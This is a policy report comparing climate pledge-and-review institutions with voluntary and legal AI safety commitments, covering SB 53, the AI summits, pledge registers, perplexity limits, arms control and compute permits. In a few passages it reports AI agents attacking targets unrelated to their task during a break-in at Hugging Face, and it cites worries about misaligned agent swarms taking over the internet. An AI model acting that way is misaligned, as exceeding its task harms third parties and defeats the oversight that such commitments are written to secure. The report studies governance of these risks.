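| Who is covered | Companies that sign. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
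| What they publish or report | A safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the day of release | A safety framework and model reports, much as in SB 53 |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office, within days for the worst | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
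| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Does the company write its own standard? | Yes, but the code names four risks it must cover | Yes, but it must follow what it writes | Yes |
| In force | AI Act duties since August 2025, penalties since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

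A company that refuses to sign the European code, as Meta did, must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be an early test of these powers. For a developer with $100 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $3 billion in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

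SB 53 fixes several weaknesses of the voluntary pledges. A large developer can no longer decline to publish a framework, as eight Seoul signatories had. It can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and give a reason. This should expose changes like OpenAI's unannounced decision in 2025 to stop requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Google's 22-day delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would probably have broken the law's rule on model reports. However, Google had called that release experimental, and the law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate a model.

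The United States still has no federal law on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe three proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The MONITOR Act is the furthest from the voluntary model, because the government would have to approve an advanced model as safe enough before its developer could release it.

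### Conditions that helped

In both fields, legislators could copy a format that companies were already using. Most large British companies were counting scope 1 emissions before 2013, and the leading American AI developers had all published frameworks before SB 53. The White House commitments of 2023 had less influence on later laws, perhaps because, as Wang and colleagues complain, they were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had met them.

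The format also needed authority from a public body. In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, Dan Firger, an adviser on climate finance, draws on interviews with dozens of people who built the climate frameworks. He credits sponsorship by financial regulators, a simple message that climate was a business issue, and a rollout over about ten years. He blames part of the later backlash on frameworks that moved from financial risk into wider social questions, and on too many overlapping initiatives. For AI, he advises working through financial regulators rather than technology ministries. New York has partly done this by putting its new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, but most AI rules have not come through financial regulators.

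Voluntary disclosure also became law more easily when legislators asked for little more than companies were already doing. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. He then commissioned a report from experts, who recommended more transparency, and a year later he signed SB 53. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The governor signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version dropped the ban, cut the fines and followed SB 53 closely. Companies that already do what such a law requires have a reason to support it, because it costs them little and binds their rivals.

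Demand from the people who use disclosures was much stronger for climate than it has been for AI. Investors asked for emissions data year after year because they thought it would help them value companies. For AI, the pressure has come mostly from legislators, researchers and campaigners, and it has grown after incidents. That may be enough to pass a law, but nobody yet relies on AI safety reports in their daily work the way some investors rely on emissions figures. Fewer users would therefore object if a government tried to repeal the reporting rules.

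### When a law freezes a weak standard

The UK left scope 3 out in 2013 to spare businesses the cost. The SEC also left it out in 2024, and a court has now blocked scope 3 disclosure in California. The gap began in voluntary practice and has been hard to close, even though Deng and colleagues' results suggest that companies were moving emissions into scope 3.

The equivalent gap in AI law is the lack of a risk threshold. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks, the best got only 35%. A company with a low-scoring framework could still comply with SB 53 by adding a few missing topics.

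Enforcement may lead companies to promise less. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to remove any promise it might not keep. A company can also put its more ambitious promises somewhere else. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped the implied promise to pause from the voluntary document. The split is reasonable if it lets a company promise more than the law requires, but readers need to know which document a state can enforce.

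Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so a frontier model can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature has to pass them.

Raising the legal standard could be harder than updating its definitions, because of the California climate ruling. Federal trial judges in the state must follow the Ninth Circuit, and they may see a similar divide between facts and predictions in AI disclosures. The results of a completed safety test resemble scope 1 emissions, because both are facts about a company's own product or operations. An assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is more like the predictions in SB 261. AI companies might still lose a challenge to required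 risk assessments, since the danger comes from something they sell and the subject is less partisan than climate policy. Even so, a legislature that wants its law to last would be wise to base it mainly on test results, incidents and dates, and to write any limit on acceptable risk as a direct safety rule. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them.

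## Does a pledge cycle need a permanent institution?

A pledge cycle needs someone to keep a record of past promises and put them back on the agenda, but this can be done with far smaller institutions than the climate regime has built. In November 2026 the UN climate talks failed to produce an overall political deal, but countries kept submitting reports, experts kept reviewing them, and some unfinished business moved automatically to the next conference. The AI summits have no staff or rules to keep such work going. A project that one host starts tends to lapse unless some government or organisation keeps paying for it.

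### What stays when the COP moves

The COP has a different host each year. Turkey followed Brazil in 2026, and Ethiopia is next. The host normally provides the president, who runs the talks and promotes a few priorities, but most of the system stays in place.

The climate secretariat has been in Bonn since 1996 and has about 450 staff. Governments each pay a share of its core budget, which is €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, and donors fund extra work. The staff run the registries of pledges and reports, choose the expert review teams and organise two weeks of negotiations in Bonn every June, where officials prepare decisions for the COP.

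Much of the agenda also comes from the treaties and earlier decisions. COP31 in Antalya had 165 mandated items, according to remarks by Simon Stiell, head of the UNFCCC secretariat (*These are crucial days ahead for climate cooperation*, 2026). A host can't skip an inconvenient global stocktake, because the Paris Agreement fixes the schedule.

The IPCC is separate from the climate convention and predates it. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Hundreds of unpaid scientists write its main assessments every five to seven years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. Negotiators therefore start from the same account of the science whichever country hosts the talks.

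Permanent institutions still depend on governments for money. The United States owed more than a fifth of the secretariat's core budget when President Trump ended its contributions in 2025, and the charity Bloomberg Philanthropies offered to cover the gap.

### What survived in Antalya

COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late, and was the longest COP in history. Turkey shared the presidency with Australia, which led the negotiations. The two had decided to seek a "cover decision", a non-mandated political statement summing up the conference, which they called the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. The text had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

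In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the collapse mostly on the EU's insistence on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. They say many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its weaknesses. Their account comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the EU's position, and relies partly on unnamed sources, but it matches Carbon Brief's on who rejected the text.

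Losing the pact did little damage to the reporting system, because the work had continued on its own schedule and the pact would only have added praise for it. A UNFCCC draft of the text would have welcomed 140 first transparency reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 countries' participation in the question sessions, up from 134, 86 and 49 at the end of July.

Governments also adopted decisions on many of the mandated items. UNFCCC's *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) lists progress on measuring adaptation to climate change, a three-year extension of work on helping workers and communities through the energy transition, and new arrangements for the Adaptation Fund. Carbon Brief describes some of the outcomes as fairly limited or procedural. The decisions therefore show that the system can keep working through a political failure, but not that it achieves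 much.

Some mandated items failed too. The most important for pledge and review was guidance on what a national pledge (NDC) should contain, which governments had already put off in 2024. Under Rule 16 of the climate convention's draft rules of procedure, an item left unfinished at one session automatically goes on the next session's agenda unless the parties decide otherwise. Chatterjee and Kung report that the chairs applied this rule to the NDC guidance, a work programme on cutting emissions faster, and reform of the decision-making process itself.

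In 2027, Ethiopia will therefore have to take up the argument about national pledges. The rule guarantees only another discussion, but the AI summits can't guarantee even that. When eight companies missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, no rule required the next host to put the matter on the agenda.

### What permanence costs

A permanent agenda can prolong a deadlock as well as preserve a promise. Governments have never agreed on voting rules, so the rules of procedure are still a draft and important decisions need consensus. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention so that a vote could settle a deadlock. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) notes that COP31 put the proposal on hold on its first day.

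The collapse in Antalya increased the pressure for change. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, called for comprehensive reform of the COPs, according to Anka Haber's *COP31'in ardından BM iklim zirvelerinde reform çağrısı* (2026). *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that independent experts want new voting rules. Goodfellow quotes the climate scientist Johan Rockström calling majority decisions "a top priority", and reports that Tuvalu wants the COP to examine voting as a way out of deadlock.

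Voting would speed up the talks, but it might not have made this pact stronger. By Chatterjee and Kung's count, more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's fossil fuel language, while the EU claimed that 130 countries backed it. If their count is right, the EU would have lost a vote on its own wording, and the majority could then have adopted the weaker pact over the EU's objections.

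Stiell's response, published on 3 December, keeps the consensus rule, though he said the secretariat would support any changes to the process that governments agree on. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) reports that the secretariat will advise COP presidencies more forcefully, work with governments throughout the year to spot obstacles, and focus more on carrying out existing commitments.

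The UN climate chief also wants successive COPs to build on each other "rather than operating as discrete annual events", and *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy* (Das, 2026) lists continuity between presidencies among his five priorities. He makes this complaint even though the secretariat he heads has existed for three decades. Staff and registries preserve the paperwork, but a new presidency can still spend most of its political effort on its own project, as Turkey and Australia did with the pact.

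### How one AI summit hands over to the next

Each AI summit's host chooses its name, theme and guests. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Governments settle on the next host informally. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland expressed interest at the Paris summit in 2025 and confirmed its offer in January 2026, leaving the final decision to the New Delhi summit in February. Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host in 2027. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028.

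Hosts do talk to each other. Switzerland prepared its offer in close collaboration with India, and in October Parmelin called India a key partner for the Geneva summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). But this help between organisers doesn't oblige the Swiss to ask what became of the promises companies made in Seoul.

The table shows what happened to some of the main undertakings.

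| Summit | Undertaking | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | An international scientific report on advanced AI | Continued: an interim version before Seoul, then full editions before Paris and New Delhi |
| Seoul, 2024 | Companies to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit | Twelve of twenty had one by December 2025, but no summit has formally reviewed them |
| Seoul, 2024 | Governments to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit | Lapsed: Paris produced no shared thresholds |
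| Seoul, 2024 | Cooperation between national AI safety institutes | Continued as a network with its own meetings |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Companies to share data on AI use and improve tests in more languages | Too early to judge, and no body has the job of checking |

The two projects that continued had people assigned to run them. The British government's AI institute staffs the scientific report, and the national institutes pay for their own work in the network. The government thresholds had a deadline but no office responsible for meeting it, and France, the next host, used its summit to promote investment and AI in the public interest instead.

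If the thresholds had not lapsed and governments had agreed on what counts as a severe risk, companies would have had an outside standard for the limits they now set themselves in their pledges.

### The plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place in June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre. *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a page from BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office, gives it two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. La Télé reports that Switzerland also wants to focus on developing countries' access to AI and on connecting rules with science and practice.

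In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council expected to pay for the summit from existing budgets, outside contributions and sponsorship. Sponsors are not allowed to influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This rule is useful because the likely sponsors include companies that might have to account for broken promises.

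The summit's budget of nearly six million Swiss francs covers a two-day meeting and its preparation. The climate secretariat's much larger budget, about €41 million a year, pays for staff who stay on after a meeting ends. COP hosts pay most of the cost of their own conferences on top of that.

It's unclear how involved the UN will be. ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) describes the UN's technology agency, the ITU, and other UN partners as co-hosts, but the Swiss announcements name only government departments as organisers. The article may have confused the summit with AI for Good, a separate event the ITU runs each year in Geneva, because it reports a speech given there.

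Switzerland's aims also make a strict review of old pledges unlikely. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, described the main goal as showing that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. He supports international AI governance if it is "minimal", according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

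Linda de Ventura and 14 other Swiss members of parliament proposed using the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe AI risks. The government opposed their motion but partly shared their concerns, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports. However, it has recommended accepting a cross-party request for greater ambition and more money, according to a column in *Parldigi direkt* by Andrey (2026), one of the politicians behind the request.

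Andrey proposes making Geneva for AI what Basel is for banks, with an independent Swiss laboratory to test AI models. Since 1974, a committee of central banks and regulators has met in Basel to negotiate standards for bank safety. These standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, but the committee has a standing membership and a small secretariat, so it can notice when countries fail to adopt what they agreed. The Basel model may suit companies' AI pledges better than the COP, because a few regulators with technical expertise could meet often without needing the consent of almost 200 governments.

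### Who could keep a register of company pledges?

Several existing bodies could provide some continuity between AI summits. The table lists each body's mandate and how well suited it would be to keeping a basic register of companies' promises, deadlines and evidence of delivery.

| Body | Mandate | Could it keep the register? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them | Partly: it could publish a regular count of promises kept |
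| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year, without prescribing policy | Poor fit: it reviews science, not companies' conduct |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments and others together yearly to discuss AI governance | Not by itself, but governments could ask UN staff to do it |
| Network of national AI institutes | Improve and compare methods of testing AI | Partly: it could assess the technical evidence |
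| OECD | Support economic and policy cooperation among its members, including on AI | Yes: it already publishes companies' answers under its voluntary reporting framework |

The International AI Safety Report is the most closely tied to the summits, since governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park. Its second edition already counts how many companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But independent scientists come together to write each edition, and a register needs someone to update it between editions and respond when a company disputes its entry.

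The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue with one resolution in August 2025. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, and its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Both bodies have more countries behind them than the AI summits do. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and a register of mostly American companies would be harder to run without American cooperation.

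The first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, attracted several thousand people, according to La Télé. A meeting that large is suited to presenting a register but not to compiling one. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, so the UN could also use the yearly meeting to ask companies for updates.

Ten founding members, including Britain, Japan, the United States and the EU, launched the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Its members can judge the quality of a safety test better than any diplomat. But each institute answers to its own government, and several depend on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. An institute that publicly marked a developer as overdue could lose some of that access.

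That leaves the OECD as the easiest choice. It has permanent staff, a public website and existing contacts with many of the companies, and it needs no one's permission to copy published promises into a register. China isn't a member, so the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul might ignore the OECD's requests. The register could still show what they promised and that they had published no framework.

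The UN climate secretariat runs a portal called NAZCA that tracks climate commitments by companies, cities and other groups that are not parties to the Paris Agreement. Simon Stiell, who heads the secretariat, plans to redevelop it into an authoritative record of whether these groups carry out their commitments, according to UNFCCC. He also stressed that governments would remain in charge of the negotiations. An AI register could work the same way, with permanent staff reporting missed deadlines to governments, which would decide how to respond.

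### The case for moving from host to host

The AI summits have been fast partly because they had no institution to work through. Companies signed the Seoul commitments six months after the first summit. At the UN, governments agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue, but the dialogue first met 22 months later, and frontier AI can change a great deal in that time.

Without a consensus rule, willing governments can also proceed when others refuse. About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's declaration, although the United States and Britain did not. In Antalya, by contrast, one group of countries blocked the pact for everyone. The drawback of proceeding without consensus is that organizers can call a summit a success even if the United States has rejected its main agreement.

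Flexibility helped India bring languages and developing countries into the discussion, which an agenda fixed at Bletchley Park might have left out. Hosting also gives a head of government a personal stake in the result. Presidents and prime ministers will travel to an event that another leader has organised and publicised, and chief executives will come to meet them, but neither group would probably attend a technical committee's yearly meeting.

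The same incentive discourages hosts from checking old promises, since a new pledge gets them more attention than a report that companies have not kept the last one. The COP also has rotating hosts, but it has a permanent secretariat, which the AI summits lack. With only twenty Seoul signatories, a secretariat for the summits could start with a handful of staff. Geneva could also adopt its own version of Rule 16, so that any pledge companies have neither kept, replaced nor openly withdrawn goes on the next host's agenda, starting with the United Arab Emirates.

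## Where does the climate comparison fail for AI?

The climate comparison is weakest on timing. A country that misses an emissions target can make up some of the shortfall later, and a review every five years is frequent enough to catch it. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time, and one accident could do great harm before anyone reviews the pledge meant to prevent it. In other ways, AI is the easier case. Far fewer parties have to agree, and governments can compel companies to keep their promises, while nobody can force governments to meet their climate pledges.

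### Few developers, and companies instead of states

Nearly 200 parties had to accept the Paris Agreement, so climate negotiations could not move as fast as the AI debate, which four people can change in a day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. They signed nothing and did not agree on what "slow" meant.

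A small group also depends more on each member. Emissions cuts add up, so other countries' cuts still helped when the United States left the Paris Agreement. But if one of four leading AI developers ignored a limit on dangerous models, it could build the system that the other three had agreed not to build. AI commitments therefore need every leading developer, including the Chinese ones, more than they need many signatories.

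Having companies make the pledges also has both advantages and drawbacks. A company can act without asking a parliament. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. But agreements between rivals can raise antitrust objections, as the banks' net-zero alliance did, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support. Companies also merge and change their names, as xAI did after signing in Seoul, so a register has to record who is now responsible for each promise.

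The greatest advantage of voluntary AI commitments over climate pledges is that companies are subject to national law. California turned the safety framework into a legal duty within two years, while no legislature above the Paris Agreement's members could do the same with their pledges.

### Is there an AI equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide?

The most developed candidate for a measure to compare developers is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity usually goes with greater ability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers would promise not to go below a set perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

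However, perplexity misses the capability that models gain from reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that later stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well at prediction but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage developers to get more from reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but says a complete system would have to address such drawbacks.

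The figures are also hard to compare because developers split text into tokens, the pieces that models read, in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their errors per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring error per character would solve this.

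Cheating is harder to prevent in AI than in climate diplomacy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. This would make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would understate its abilities.

Even a perfect version of perplexity would measure a model's ability rather than its danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two equally capable models can differ greatly in their safeguards. Perplexity could therefore help set a common limit, but nobody could use it to add up companies' pledges and calculate an ambition gap.

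Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The second comes closer to measuring danger, but a company with good oversight and very capable models may still be riskier than one with neither.

### How many model generations fit into five years?

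If OpenAI had made a five-year safety pledge during the Glasgow COP in November 2021, the pledge would have come up for renewal in November 2026. In between, OpenAI released three new generations of GPT: GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces a chart in which OpenAI's released models run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) counts 13 models in OpenAI's data. OpenAI has released about a dozen of them, or one every five months over the five years.

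A pledge written before GPT-3.5 would probably have contained nothing useful about agents that break into other companies' systems, so it would have been badly out of date by its first review.

Progress on OpenAI's test has also sped up. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, so a drop that used to take five years now takes about eight and a half months. The recent rate is based on less than a year of data and may not last, but it is a reason not to fix the review interval for long.

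A review every six months would roughly match the pace of model releases, with an extra one before any model much more capable than the last. Companies could renew the whole pledge once a year. This is within the range that researchers have proposed for updating limits on computing power, from "every couple of months" to yearly, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Frequent reviews would be impractical for countries, whose emissions figures can be two years old, but a developer has its test results as soon as the tests finish.

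### Sudden harm and weaker scientific agreement

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the damage, so a group that delivers 90% of its promised cuts gets most of the benefit. The harm from AI accidents may not build up gradually like this. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if nine out of ten developers kept their own agents from doing this, the tenth developer's agents could still cause that damage.

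Pledge and review mostly detects failures after they happen, which is a serious problem for AI. Companies would have to pass checks before training or releasing the most dangerous models.

Sudden harm can at least provide a clear warning. The leaders' statements in September followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. But a climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, cautions against relying on crises. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to changes proportionate to the problem.

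The essay also notes that climate campaigners had time to build a scientific consensus, but AI safety advocates still lack one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that asking American and Chinese experts about AI's risks and the best remedies would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Tests don't settle the matter either, as Anthropic found when its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge.

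Weaker agreement about the size of AI's risks makes it hard to set a goal like 2°C. It hinders promises about procedure less, since people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree that a company should test for it and publish the results.

### Does cooperation get easier with time?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay about artificial general intelligence, argues that climate cooperation gets easier over time and an AI race does not. It ranks the outcomes for each of two players from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

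| Game | Both hold back | Only this player holds back | Only this player goes ahead | Both go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, short term | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Climate, long term | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AGI, short and long term | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the short-term climate game, each player does better by polluting, whatever the other does. In the long term, a stable climate becomes the best outcome, so a player who trusts the other to cut emissions will cut them too. The essay gives three reasons for the change: climate damage reduces the gains from polluting, countries meet repeatedly, and everyone can see the harm. An AI developer's lead, by contrast, may grow with time. The first to succeed may win permanently, and outsiders can't easily see who is ahead or who is cutting corners.

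The climate half of this argument is too optimistic, because worse damage doesn't remove the temptation to leave emissions cuts to others. In the common-pot game, worse damage would raise the return on each unit contributed, but a selfish player would still keep everything until that return rose from 0.4 to more than 1. Cheap solar and wind power have probably done more to make cooperation easier. Even so, the third round of Paris pledges was no stronger than the second.

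There are also good replies to the AI half of the argument. The essay concedes that the prize may not be real. Suppose, for illustration, that winning alone is worth 100 to a developer, joint restraint is worth 70, and an accident leaves everyone with nothing. Racing against a restrained rival is then the better choice only if it brings less than a 30% chance of an accident. Above that risk, AI looks like the long-term climate game. But a developer that expects its rival to race anyway gains little by holding back, because the rival's accident would hurt it too. Joint restraint therefore requires each developer to believe in the danger and to believe that the others do too.

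Having few developers makes this easier because they can watch each other closely. They also interact more often than the essay assumes. A dozen releases in five years give them many chances to respond to each other's conduct, at least until one gains a decisive lead. Amodei adds that being careful can benefit the company itself. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

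The companies' own calls for limits are further evidence that they don't see racing as the best outcome. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Pachocki and Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. The statement also confirms part of the race argument, because it says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

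Companies have taken only modest steps on their own. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026) considers this period absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland (2026) is less critical in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He estimates that using the rule throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These forecasts are uncertain and come from his group's model.

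Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei also accepts that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. The race argument is therefore strongest between countries. A law could change the incentives among American companies.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and, later, exporting the chemicals to them. Each new member made it more expensive to stay out, so the treaty, unlike the Paris Agreement, did not depend on shame.

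For AI, the closest equivalent that members could withhold is advanced chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking cooperation on safety. Because China already can't buy the best chips, threatening to withhold them is a weak incentive. Offering to sell them would be a stronger one, but it would help China catch up.

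Chemical companies could also switch to selling substitutes, but AI developers have no safer product that would give them the same advantage over their rivals. Customs officers cannot stop a model's weights from crossing a border, because anyone who has them can copy them over the internet.

Finke sees a different problem with applying the ozone treaties' timing to AI. In 1985, governments began with a convention that set no binding limits, and they worked out the details later. This suited a problem that developed slowly. For AI, he would impose limits first and use the following years to decide when to relax them.

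### Arms control

Arms-control treaties usually limit something inspectors can count. The 1991 START treaty limited American and Soviet nuclear forces for 15 years and set up detailed inspections. Either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

Finke proposes similar terms for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. It would run for five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for raising the cap. A member could leave with four months' notice. Builders have completed a large AI data centre in about that time, so this would give members some chance to respond if an outsider was about to catch up. But any exit clause makes a treaty fragile. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

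Inspection is the larger difficulty. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build them, but an inspector who sees how a company trains its models may learn its most valuable secrets. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material. That may be enough for the American public, but China would be unlikely to accept it from an American evaluator.

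A country that limits its missiles keeps enough to retaliate if the other side cheats, but an AI developer that falls behind may have no such protection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reasonably describes AI arms control as possibly imperative but difficult to achieve.

### Tradable permits for computing power

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes adapting the EU's carbon market, where emissions have fallen by about 47% since 2005. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-risk training and issue permits that developers could trade. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same work. A training run using 100 units of computing power might require 80 permits from a careful company and 150 from a careless one.

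Computing power is easy to measure, but Christoph accepts that it isn't the same as harm. Trading works for carbon because it doesn't matter which factory emits a tonne, whereas with AI it matters which company trains the most powerful model. The richest developer could buy enough permits to train a model larger than any before. The adjustment for safeguards would help, but it relies on the same disputed safety tests that a simple count of computing power was supposed to avoid.

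Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If their efficiency doubled every year, the same cap on computation would allow the equivalent of 32 times as much training after five years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) fears that unmonitored computers may soon be powerful enough to train dangerous models.

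Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead that each company log all its computing power and limit the share it spends on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and much of the rest goes to serving customers. They estimate that strict audits could keep errors to about 6%. Auditors would still have to decide which research makes models more capable, and much safety research does that too.

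### Which climate lessons survive?

| Climate lesson | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report in a common format and explain gaps | Yes | This needs no common unit of risk |
| Keep a permanent record of promises | Yes | AI companies change their names, models and policies quickly |
| Judge pledges by delivery, not announcement | Yes | A promise costs no more to make in AI than in climate policy |
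| Turn voluntary formats into law | Yes, more easily | Governments have power over companies |
| Reduce the cost of acting for those who follow | Partly | Published research helps everyone, but a delay still costs each company its place in the race |
| Renew pledges every five years | No | OpenAI released about a dozen models in that time |
| Get everyone to join, then raise ambition | No | One missing leader can undo the others' restraint, and there may be no time to raise ambition later |
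| Add up pledges and compare them with a goal | No | AI has no agreed unit of danger |
| Let parties miss targets without penalty | No, for the most dangerous models | A company may be unable to repair the harm afterwards |
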